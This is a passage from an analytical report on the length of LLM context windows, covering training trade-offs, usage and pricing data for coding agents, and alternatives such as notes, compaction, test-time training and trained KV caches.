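They also give a mathematical argument. Let I(*k*) be the least information about the training task that the weights must hold for a model with a window of *k* tokens to reach a given accuracy. For any longer window *m*:

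I(*m*) ≤ I(*k*)

The inequality holds because a model with the longer window could ignore the extra text and make the same predictions as one with the shorter window, so it never needs to store more. This shows only that a model could do as well with less stored knowledge, not that training produces such a model.

The fine-tuning experiment tests this more directly. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, and placed eight documents before each question. They kept the number of documents fixed and varied their relevance by drawing none, four or all eight from the question's subject.

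Models trained with eight relevant documents did better than models trained with irrelevant ones when the test documents supported the right answer. When tested without documents, they were 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate, and the difference was statistically significant at every model size except eight billion parameters. They were also easier to mislead. Their accuracy fell by 18 to 43 points more when misleading documents replaced supporting ones.

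Relevant documents also shifted the changes made in training away from the feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts, and towards attention. Models answered better without documents when the researchers let only the feed-forward layers change, and relied more on the documents when only attention could change. This is good evidence for the mechanism in fine-tuning, but weaker evidence for it in pre-training, where the researchers measured the same shift without intervening.

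The effect also depends on the task. Across four artificial tasks, models came to rely on examples in the context window for two, but not for simple arithmetic or a shift cipher applied to digits.

### Whether the result applies to large models

The best window in these experiments depended on the length of the test questions. The multiple-choice questions averaged 65 tokens and the SuperGLUE items 135. Across five sets of tests, the best training window was 15 to 32 times the average length of a test item. If that ratio held for 50,000-token tasks, the best window would be between 750,000 and 1.6 million tokens. That is an extreme extrapolation, since no set averaged more than about 500 tokens. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show that long windows are bad for the long tasks people use them for.

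The fixed token budget matters too. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, trained small models on 200 million to 750 million tokens and found that the best window grew with the amount of training data. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = error of a perfect predictor + error from imperfect learning

A longer window lowers the first part, because a perfect predictor has more text to use, but raises the second, because the model has more complicated patterns to learn. More data reduces the second part, which makes the best window longer. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on over 3,000 times as many tokens as each model in the August experiments, so its best window is probably longer than 8,192 tokens, but nobody has measured how much longer.

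Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SkyLadder* that billion-parameter models did better on ordinary benchmarks when trained with shorter windows. Lengthening the window gradually during training raised benchmark scores by up to 3.7 percent and made training up to 22 percent faster than using a long window throughout, and results on long tasks were as good or better. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from using long sequences too early.

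Their results also show that abundant context cannot fully explain the disadvantage of longer windows. Shorter windows performed better even when the long ones held unrelated web pages, which offer little to copy.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also compared finished models, testing Microsoft's Phi-3 with windows of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Olmo 3 before and after its extension from 8,000 to 65,000. The versions with longer windows did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons on short tasks, which shows that the problem can persist in models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, these versions had also been trained further on different text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of the new data.

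The share of long text in the training data affects how much a model loses on short tasks. In early trials for Olmo 3, a late stage with 66 percent long text lowered scores on short tasks by 2.5 points, while one with 34 percent lowered them by only 0.8. The developers chose the smaller share. Jia and colleagues saw a loss of 0.9 points with only long text, but just 0.3 when two thirds of the text was short. NVIDIA ran 8 percent of its late training steps on 4,096-token sequences to limit such losses. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model, whose developers added a second stage to restore mathematics, coding and reasoning skills.

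*When Long Helps Short* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on long examples generally improved performance on short tasks. DeepSeek's results also suggest that a model can train at a million tokens without losing stored knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as the earlier V3.2, yet it scored higher on two tests of remembered facts (33.9 against 27.1 and 30.1 against 28.3) and only half a point lower on a third. Better training data may explain the gains, but any damage from long sequences was small enough for other improvements to outweigh it.

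### Making long training data

Developers can make long training data by adding tasks to existing documents. Olmo 3's developers chose prominent terms in a scientific paper, had another model write tasks about them, such as counting how often a word appears, and inserted the tasks into the paper. The resulting model did better on RULER than one trained on natural documents alone.

In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues had a model write questions about 8 to 15 pages of a document. They then put each question after the full document, so the model being trained had to find the right pages. Training on five billion tokens of this data raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on questions about long documents from 50.6 to 57.7. The trained model also worked well on inputs of 512,000 tokens,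 although its training sequences were no longer than about 131,000. It kept most of its skill at short tasks.

The training task mattered as much as the length. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model to transcribe whole documents instead, its score fell by 17 points. Further training on instructions turned that loss into a gain of only three points.

Another method, described in *NExtLong*, builds sequences of 128,000 and 512,000 tokens from shorter, ordinary web documents. It splits a document into pieces and places similar but irrelevant passages between them, so that the model has to connect the right pieces across the distractors. Synthetic documents may have wider benefits. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports better prediction of both shorter and longer texts, but half of the "longer" texts had fewer than about 1,230 tokens, so the result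 is weak evidence about windows of a million tokens.

Agent records may become the best source of long training data. In a long programming session, a test can fail because of a change the agent made hours earlier, so the record contains distant connections that most web pages lack. Companies can also produce more of these records by running more agents. Jia and colleagues note that GLM-5, a Chinese model with a 200,000-token training length, was trained partly on synthetic agent records and code repositories. But its developers combined these with other long data, so the benefit of the agent records alone is unknown.

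More long data does seem to keep helping, at least at moderate lengths. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained models on sequences of 32,000 tokens and measured their error on tokens that depend on distant text. They fitted this formula:

log(error) = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ S^β + C ÷ L^γ + D

*N* is the number of parameters, *S* the number of tokens in short training and *L* the number in long training. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the results. Each of the first three terms shrinks more and more slowly as its quantity grows. When fitted to smaller models, the formula predicted larger models' results with an average error below 2 percent. A 1.2-billion-parameter model was still improving after about 100 billion tokens of long training, and the gains carried over to agent tasks.

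Soofi S's developers found the opposite. They stopped training at the million-token length after 100 billion tokens because the model's loss, its average prediction error, was no longer improving. The two results may be compatible, because most tokens depend mainly on nearby words, so average loss can stay flat while a model gets better at using distant text. The difference could also come from the data, since Soofi S's collection of mathematical texts had only two documents in its 128,000-token group and none in the longer groups.

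### The time limit on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting its weights according to the results. Developers use it to teach agents to work over long periods. The model usually has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the outcome, so longer tasks mean fewer rounds of learning in a given time.

The table assumes that a model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 100 consecutive rounds of practice. It leaves out the time spent waiting for tools.

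| Tokens written per attempt | Time per attempt | Time for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10 million | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100 million | 12 days | 3.2 years |

More chips let a model make more attempts in each round, but they don't shorten the round. The delay also slows research, because developers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said of experiments on models that think for longer, "It's actually much harder when they take three hours to respond." In an interview quoted by Epoch AI, he called this perhaps the strongest argument that AI progress will take a long time.

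This argument is based on how research works, not on a measurement of how much it has slowed. Developers can shorten the wait by rewarding progress partway through a task, starting practice from a saved point near the difficult part, or using faster chips. The limit applies mainly to text that the model writes. A model can read a long archive far faster than it could write it, so it can still practise quickly on questions about long documents.

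### Whether data or training time could stop growth

A shortage of data is unlikely to have caused the plateau at a million tokens. DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the Soofi S developers all trained at that length, and Subquadratic trained SubQ Savant on inputs of several million tokens. Google had a working ten-million-token version of Gemini in 2024.

Data could become a limit somewhere above ten million tokens, because almost no natural documents are that long. A hundred billion tokens make 100,000 sequences of a million tokens but only 1,000 of 100 million. Developers would then have to rely on synthetic data or on models that can handle inputs far longer than those they were trained on. Wang and colleagues' model handled inputs four times its training length, which is encouraging but far from a hundredfold increase.

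Training time is more likely to limit what agents can do with long windows than to limit the length of the windows. A company could offer a 100-million-token window for searching archives without training a model on tasks of that length. Teaching an agent to use months of its own work would take much longer, and adding documents or chips would not remove the delay.

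## What prices and usage records say about demand for longer windows

Most requests to language models are a few thousand tokens long, less than one percent of what a flagship model accepts. Coding agents typically send around 100,000 tokens, and a few of their sessions reach the million-token limit. Developers with access to windows longer than 200,000 tokens clearly use the extra length, but there is much less evidence that many customers would pay for more than a million tokens.

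### Input lengths in chat and mixed use

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on OpenRouter's records, that the average input grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025. The average roughly doubled each year, growing somewhat faster than flagship windows have since May 2024. At this rate, it would still take more than seven years to reach a million tokens.

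Programming accounted for most of the increase. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while inputs in other categories were short and hardly grew. Programming's share of all tokens rose during 2025 from about 11 percent to more than half. The average therefore rose partly because people changed what they use models for, and the increase does not mean that the same users are sending longer texts.

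A few very long requests can pull up an average, so the median is a better guide to typical use. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests made to one platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The monthly median input stayed in the thousands of tokens all year. The platform's total input works out to an average of about 5,800 tokens per request, close to OpenRouter's. Most inputs were between about 100 and 100,000 tokens.

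Users who joined the platform later tended to send longer inputs, but the overall median barely changed. The platform mainly runs open models, and one of the most used, DeepSeek-V3.2, is used mostly for chat and role-play. Customers who pay for the strongest models may well send longer inputs. Neither study covers the AI companies' own chat apps.

### Input lengths in coding agents

An agent resends its whole history at every step, so the length of its input mostly depends on how long the session has run. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In the median Claude step, the input contained about 126,000 tokens of history and 857 new tokens.

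Other records show similar lengths. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) covers 11.69 million requests from agents over two weeks, with a median input of about 70,000 tokens and a median output of 188. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a median input of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for agents running on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and longer inputs in a public dataset called WEKA.

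| Records | Median input in tokens | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| Production agents, two weeks | 70,026 | not given |
| GLM-5.3 agents | 50,000 to 100,000 | not given |
| WEKA | 100,000 to 200,000 | about a third above 200,000 |
| Codex (history only) | 115,584 | 10% above 201,600, 1% above 231,040 |
| Claude Code (history only) | 126,180 | 10% above 467,082, 1% above 918,111 |

The last two rows are the best evidence about demand. The medians are nearly the same, but the Codex lengths stop abruptly a little above 230,000 tokens. Only 6 of about 217,000 Codex steps reread more than 256,000 tokens, compared with 24 percent of Claude steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Codex's shorter window. At least 16 of the 43 developers used both products, so different habits probably don't explain the difference, though some of them may have chosen Claude for their longest jobs.

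Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for 63 percent of the Claude use in the logs, so these developers evidently ran long sessions with it despite its low MRCR score.

The million-token limit itself affected few steps. If input lengths follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) that matches Claude's median and 90th percentile, about 2 percent of steps would exceed a million tokens without the limit. This is probably an underestimate, because a session that reaches the limit restarts from a short summary, and its later steps are counted as short. The logs come from a small group of heavy users, many of them researchers who build computer systems.

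Long sessions matter commercially out of proportion to their number. The median session in the logs would have cost $0.61 at list prices, but the average was $9.70, because a few sessions were enormous. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration in a commercial coding product served by Alibaba, where the largest quarter of sessions used more than 80 percent of the tokens during two peak hours in May 2026. A company could therefore have good reason to offer a longer window even if only a few percent of its customers ever filled it.

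### Surcharges for long inputs

Google was charging extra for long inputs by May 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3.50 per million input tokens up to 128,000 tokens and $7 beyond that, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Anthropic did the same in August 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 4 a million-token window and doubled the input price above 200,000 tokens. At first it offered the longer window only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit.

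In March 2026, Anthropic removed its surcharge on long requests for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* states that a request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000. At the time, Google charged double above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI charged double above 272,000 for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI still charges extra for long prompts, while Google appears to have stopped doing so for its newest models. Google Cloud lists an input price of $4 per million tokens for Gemini 4, apparently at any length. That is double the promotional price for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), Morph expected that promotion to end on 30 November. Google still doubles the price above 200,000 tokens for its third-generation Pro model, but not for the cheaper Flash models.

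| Model | Input price per million tokens | Price for long inputs | Cost of a 900,000-token input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $20 above 272,000 tokens | $18.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | no surcharge | $9.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | apparently no surcharge | $3.60 |

Once a request crosses the threshold, OpenAI's surcharge applies to the whole request. With GPT-6 Astra, 272,000 input tokens cost $2.72 and 273,000 cost $5.46, and the output price also rises by half. A customer who pays by the token therefore has a strong reason to shorten a history just before it reaches the threshold, even if the model could use the extra text well.

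For agents, the price of rereading matters more than the price of new input. The provider keeps the KV cache of the earlier history and charges less for tokens it can reuse. But an agent rereads the same history hundreds of times, so even at the lower rate, rereading made up 59.5 percent of the estimated cost in Zhu and colleagues' logs. Output made up 11.2 percent.

The companies differ most on the price of reused tokens. OpenAI charges $2 per million for long requests to GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic charges $0.25 at every length for Claude Mythos 5.1, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1. The two Claude models have the same input and output prices, and Anthropic cut Fable 5.1's reuse price to a quarter of its predecessor's. Rereading 900,000 tokens costs $1.80 at OpenAI's rate and about 23 cents at Anthropic's. Many OpenAI customers avoid the surcharge for long requests, though, because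 OpenAI exempts people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account.

Prices only loosely track the cost of processing long inputs. A model with the dense attention of Llama 3.1 70B would need nearly nine times as much computation per token for a 900,000-token input as for a 9,000-token one. Anthropic charges the same price per token for both, so either its models process long inputs far more cheaply than that, or customers with short requests help pay for the long ones. Surcharges also seem to be set more by convention than by cost, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all chose to double the input price, at thresholds from 128,000 to 272,000 tokens.

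A flat price is also hard to reconcile with the view that long inputs will soon become unaffordable. Anthropic dropped its surcharge during the memory shortage and let customers use their full rate limits at every input length. The price alone doesn't show whether Anthropic expected few customers to fill the window or wanted to attract those who would.

### The window in the Gemini app

A chat app can offer a shorter context window than its underlying model supports. Google advertises up to a million tokens for paying users of the Gemini app, but *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reported complaints that conversations lose their earlier parts much sooner. One user put the real limit at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, although the app could still accept a very large file at the start. Others said that AI Studio, Google's tool for developers,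 gave them the full window.

These reports come from a handful of people, and Google had not replied when Simons wrote the article in June 2026. If the reports are right, Google was saving memory on the users least likely to need a long window. The complaints also show that some chat users notice the difference, so short inputs in chat may partly reflect the app's limits.

### Retrieval, compaction and multiple agents

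Retrieval lets a model use a collection of documents much larger than its window. Software usually divides the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, then puts only the passages with the most similar numbers in the window. Coding agents more often search for particular words and open the files they need.

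This works well when the answer is in a few passages. Steven Johnson, who helped create Google's document tool NotebookLM, said in 2024 that it could fit 1.5 million words in the window and effectively 25 million with "various other tricks". But a search can miss a passage that uses unexpected words, and it works poorly for questions about a whole collection, such as whether any of 300 contracts lacks a certain clause.

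Compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, occurred in only 4.5 percent of Claude sessions and 18.4 percent of Codex sessions in Zhu and colleagues' logs. According to the blogger Alderson, the summary often leaves out the contents of files, so the agent has to read them again, which can nearly fill the window and force another compaction. Notes that the agent keeps in separate files can preserve some of the lost detail.

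Compacting the history can greatly reduce the number of tokens an agent rereads. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step, slightly more than the average in the Claude logs, produces 900,000 tokens of history in 450 steps. It rereads about 200 million tokens in total if it keeps the full history in its window, but about 48 million if it compacts the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000.

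| Cost of rereading | Full window | Compaction at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about $390 | about $48 |
| Claude at $0.25 per million | about $51 | about $12 |

These figures leave out the cost of new input, output and writing the summaries. Compaction saves roughly $340 at OpenAI's prices but only $39 at Anthropic's. Keeping the full history could easily be worth $39 to a company that employs programmers if it prevents one serious mistake in a day's work.

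The third substitute is to split a task among several agents. A main agent gives each helper one part, such as reading a single module of a program, and the helper returns a short report. The main agent never has to hold everything the helpers read. It can still run out of space if it manages many helpers, so Alderson expects a million-token window to make such teams more useful. Splitting tasks among agents can therefore also increase demand for long windows.

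*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) uses one company's records to make a rough comparison between heavy and light use of the context window. The company's developers used Claude Code with Opus in one period and a GLM model on the company's own computers in another. Requests to Opus averaged about 480,000 input tokens and totalled 15.3 billion. The GLM model processed about 900 million, one seventeenth as many, and the developers produced a comparable amount of code. Reusing stored history cut the cost of the Claude tokens by 88.6 percent.

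This comparison suggests that long inputs can contain a lot of text that the work doesn't need. It does not show that a substitute matches a full window, because both the models and the input lengths differed, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its quality. A better test would give one model the same tasks with a full history and with each substitute, then compare the results and the costs.

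An agent with a leaner design could also do the same work with fewer tokens. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of three agents in commercial use, found that the agents' instructions and control messages took up a significant part of the window.

### Low use as a result of price and quality

A request can also be short because longer ones were expensive or got poor answers, so past use may be a poor guide to how people would use a better window.

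Programmers' accounts fit this explanation. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused above 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. In June 2025 another programmer reported that Gemini 2.5 started to get worse at about 100,000 tokens, and avoided the problem by regularly starting over from a summary. In March 2026 Alderson ran several Claude sessions of about 500,000 tokens and noticed no loss of quality. These are impressions from three people using different models, but the length they found usable rose about twentyfold in fourteen months.

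The developers' logs support the same conclusion. After Anthropic offered a longer window without a surcharge, long sessions became common in Claude Code, while sessions in Codex stayed below its shorter limit. A 2025 forecast based only on the inputs people were sending then would have underestimated demand for million-token windows.

Longer sessions show that developers accept the extra text, but not that they would pay for it. An agent fills its window automatically unless the software compacts the history or the user starts a new session. Many developers also pay a fixed monthly subscription, so an extra 100,000 tokens costs them nothing until they reach a usage limit.

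The evidence favours the price-and-quality explanation for lengths up to about a million tokens, at least for coding, but the explanation is much less certain beyond that. Tasks that depend on exact wording across many documents are the most likely to need more than that. Alderson cites checking hundreds of contracts against one another, and argues that software is easier to work on in excerpts because programs already consist of separate parts. If he is right, coding records could understate the demand from law and finance.

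### A test of demand beyond a million tokens

The clearest test of demand for longer windows would be to randomly give some customers a window of one million tokens and others a window of four million. Both groups would have the same model, pay the same low price for each token they use, and choose when to compact their context. The model would have to be about as accurate at four million tokens as at one million.

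If many customers in the second group regularly sent inputs of more than a million tokens and completed more work as a result, low use today would mainly reflect price and quality. If they rarely sent inputs that long, a million tokens would already be enough for most of them. With agents, inputs could also grow to four million tokens without improving the work, which would mean that the windows fill only because nothing is removed from them.

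Usage records could provide weaker evidence sooner. SubQ Savant already offers a four-million-token window at a very low price, so the share of its paid requests above a million tokens would help show whether customers want longer windows. Requests that start with a large set of documents would be better evidence than long agent histories, because someone has to decide to include the documents. Heavy use would be strong evidence of demand, but light use would be harder to interpret, since customers may just prefer a stronger model.

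## Whether models that learn after deployment would replace longer windows

Models that kept updating their weights after deployment would probably reduce the need for windows of tens of millions of tokens, but they would still need windows of about today's size. In experiments, a small model that wrote its input into its weights predicted text about as well as one with the whole input in its window, but it could not find a specific detail once it had left the model's short window. Models can also use written notes, which require neither a longer window nor new weights, and they became much better at this during 2026.

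### How many tokens a job takes

An AI could learn a job over several months by keeping a record of all its experience in the context window, or by writing what it learns into its weights and discarding the record. How long a window the first approach needs depends mostly on whether the record includes images.

Ten billion tokens would hold about eight months of continuous screen recording at Epoch AI's rate for screen images, 500 tokens a second. A working year of 2,000 hours would take 3.6 billion tokens, so ten billion would hold nearly three years of full-time work.

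Text and speech take far fewer tokens. Epoch AI assumes a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

| Window | Text and speech | Screen recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 10 days | 33 minutes |
| 10 million | 100 days | 5.6 hours |
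| 35 million | about a year | 19 hours |
| 3.6 billion | about a century | a working year |

A year of text and speech would therefore need 35 times the flagship window, and a working year of screen recordings would need 3,600 times. Two thirds of the 35 million tokens of text and speech are the worker's thoughts, which no employer can record. An AI agent's history does include its reasoning, but an agent produces reasoning much faster than a person thinks. At 100 tokens a second, it would write 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day. The 35 million tokens therefore better describe a year of human experience than what an agent would accumulate in a year.

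Caching 35 million tokens would take 11.5 terabytes of memory with Llama 3.1 70B. At the estimated price of NVIDIA's Kyber rack, that memory would cost about $120 an hour for each user, or about $24 with DeepSeek-V3's smaller cache. Some skilled jobs could justify that cost. A year of screen recordings would fill two racks even with the smaller cache, so an agent would have to discard most of the images.

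### Amodei and Patel on learning on the job

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that AI might not need a new way of learning. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said models already learn in two ways. Training gives them much broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning works like human learning on the job, but is somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He said the two together "may just be enough" for AI that matches a country of geniuses.

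Amodei's main example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context window. He said that Claude Code customers seldom complained that the model lacked a year's experience at their company.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as external memory. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes. He said that models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't help them improve over time the way he can help an employee. Amodei answered that a capable model could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and ask the staff questions.

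Part of this disagreement is about records. A history of edits shows that Patel removed a joke, but may not show why. If nobody wrote down the reason, neither a longer window nor training the weights on the same history would supply it. Epoch AI makes the related point that companies would have to digitise much more of their work and share it with their models.

It is also unclear whether reading about past work gives a model the skill a person gets from doing it. Amodei's programming example shows that a model can learn facts about a company this way, but that is easier than learning someone's taste. He also thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and he considered longer windows one possible method.

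### How much models learn within a window

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

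They ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every task. The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a model scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of the 60 points it could have added, or 25 percent.

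Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4 percent, when it kept its full history in the window. It gained 18.2 percent when it instead used a notepad that it updated and reread. The notepad also cost slightly more, at $31.50 per run against $30.40. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 percent with its full history and 7.8 percent with a notepad. But Mem0, a system that automatically stores and retrieves facts, did as well as the full history on GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with a notepad than without one.

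These results support keeping the full history when it fits in the context window, although even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Models often held on to early mistakes after receiving evidence against them. The notepad helped Sonnet apply earlier lessons under changed conditions, while the full history helped it adapt after a change. Each series had only tens of tasks, the models were older than today's flagships, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes a model's weights.

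ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured improvement over longer runs, in which agents worked on 134 tasks for up to 12 hours. It fitted this curve to each model's average score after *t* hours:

score = ceiling ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ *t*)^β)

The midpoint is the time at which the model reaches half of its ceiling, and β sets the steepness. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling is 55 percent, the midpoint 0.8 hours and β 0.93. The curve gives about 30 percent after one hour and 51 percent after twelve, so most of the improvement happens within twelve hours. An agent can also raise its score by making more attempts at the same problem, without learning anything it could use on the next one. The curve is therefore weak evidence of what months of experience would add.

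### Notes kept across sessions

Before a session ends, an agent can write notes on what it has learned, then read them at the start of the next session. If it kept 1,000 tokens of notes from each of 250 working days, a year's notes would total 250,000 tokens, a quarter of a one-million-token window. However, the notes contain only what the model selected, so the method depends on how well it selects.

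Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests learning with an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised. A model plays the same part of the game ten times and can keep notes in files throughout. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing this score with the score from a run of only two playthroughs.

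In July 2026, the models' learning scores were close to zero or negative. An outside audit found that the models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. Models had become better at learning from notes, though the test covers only one game.

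Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 playthroughs, but dropped them in September because they cost much more than runs of ten and the extra playthroughs had little effect. That was before the October results, so newer models might benefit more from the extra practice. A person learning a job would probably keep improving for much longer than ten attempts.

The effect of window length on this test differed greatly between models. Epoch AI compared runs that compacted the history at 250,000 tokens with runs that used about 90 percent of the full window. With the shorter history, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points worse but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points better, which suggests that more context can distract a model as well as help it.

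A model may also lose much of its understanding when it has to rely on notes. The ARC-AGI-3 test has models explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it carried forward notes it chose, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, when OpenAI's software preserved its internal reasoning between steps and compacted long histories. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the model can evidently learn these games almost perfectly. The higher score depended on compaction rather than a longer window.

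### Test-time training

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights using the input while the model is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called TTT-E2E, which was tested on models of up to three billion parameters. Attention in these models reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so anything older can affect the answer only through the weights.

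The model works through a long input in batches of 1,000 tokens:

1. It predicts each token in the batch from the text before it.
2. It compares its predictions with the actual tokens and calculates how a small change to each adjustable weight would reduce the error.
3. It changes those weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. It reads the next batch with the new weights.

In symbols, the update after batch *i* is:

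new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the batch

The gradient is the list of changes calculated in the second step, and η sets the size of the update. An input of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. The updates change only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each block in that quarter also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training.

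An ordinary model learns little this way, because its training did not prepare it to be updated. Tandon and colleagues therefore let the model update itself on a text during training, measured its errors along the way, and adjusted the starting weights so that future updates would work better. In a small demonstration using models without attention, updating an ordinary model barely helped, while the prepared model did almost as well as one with full attention.

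TTT-E2E takes the same time to process each token however long the input is. It read inputs 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens, and NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* gives a 35-fold speedup at two million. The quality tests stopped at 128,000 tokens, so they don't show how well the method works at two million.

The three-billion-parameter TTT-E2E model predicted the next token in books slightly better than full attention at every length tested. Most of this advantage came early in the text, and some of it appeared before the model had updated its weights on any of the book, so it is not evidence of better memory. Near the end of the input, the two methods were almost equal. That is still a good result for TTT-E2E, because a model with the same short attention and no updates fell further behind as the text grew.

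Exact recall was very poor. The table shows how often each model found a hidden passkey, which was the easiest of three retrieval tests. The second column is the share of the input that fits in the 8,000-token attention window.

| Input length | Share within reach of attention | Full attention | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 24% |
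| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 6% |

The values in the last column closely follow those in the second. Apparently, the model found the passkey only when it was still inside the attention window, and the updated weights did not help. On the two harder tests at 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E scored 5 and 3 percent, compared with 86 and 64 percent for full attention.

This is because the updates store whatever helps predict later text. A novel's style and characters help with that, but a random number in the middle does not. A model that learned a job this way might develop good habits but be unable to quote last month's contract. Models could learn to store important details more reliably, but the ones in these experiments did not.

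Slow training is another obstacle. TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as an ordinary model on 8,000-token sequences, the length at which developers do most of their training. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary trained model to avoid most of the extra time, but they had not tried it.

Other versions combine weight updates with a long window. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model selects the relevant passages from its input and then trains on them. It needs access to the long text to make that selection, so this kind of test-time training would still need a long window.

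### Trained caches and sparse memories

A company that asks many questions about the same documents could train a compact KV cache to replace the full one. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025, *Cartridges*) had a model write questions and answers about short pieces of a text. They then adjusted the numbers in a small cache, but not the model's weights, until the model answered as if the relevant piece were in its context window.

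On average across the tests, the trained caches matched the quality of a full window with 38.6 times less memory. If that ratio held for Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for a year of text and speech would shrink from 11.5 terabytes to about 300 gigabytes. This estimate is rough because the tests used much smaller models and texts of at most 484,000 tokens.

The method also works on texts longer than the model's window, because the model studies the text in pieces. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cache on a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook for a model with a 128,000-token window. With the cache, the model translated much better than it did with only the first 130,000 tokens of the textbook in its window. Making a good cache took about half an hour on eight GPUs, which is reasonable for a textbook that many people consult but a lot of computation for a history that changes every minute.

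*Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) found that how much compression is possible depends heavily on the text. Accuracy on questions about stories and articles fell from 82.5 percent with the full text to 76.4 percent with a cache 100 times smaller. On calculations from financial reports, accuracy fell from 66.8 to 23.0 percent at the same compression, and to 45.0 percent at 20-fold compression. A small cache can summarise a story's themes, but a calculation may need any number in a table.

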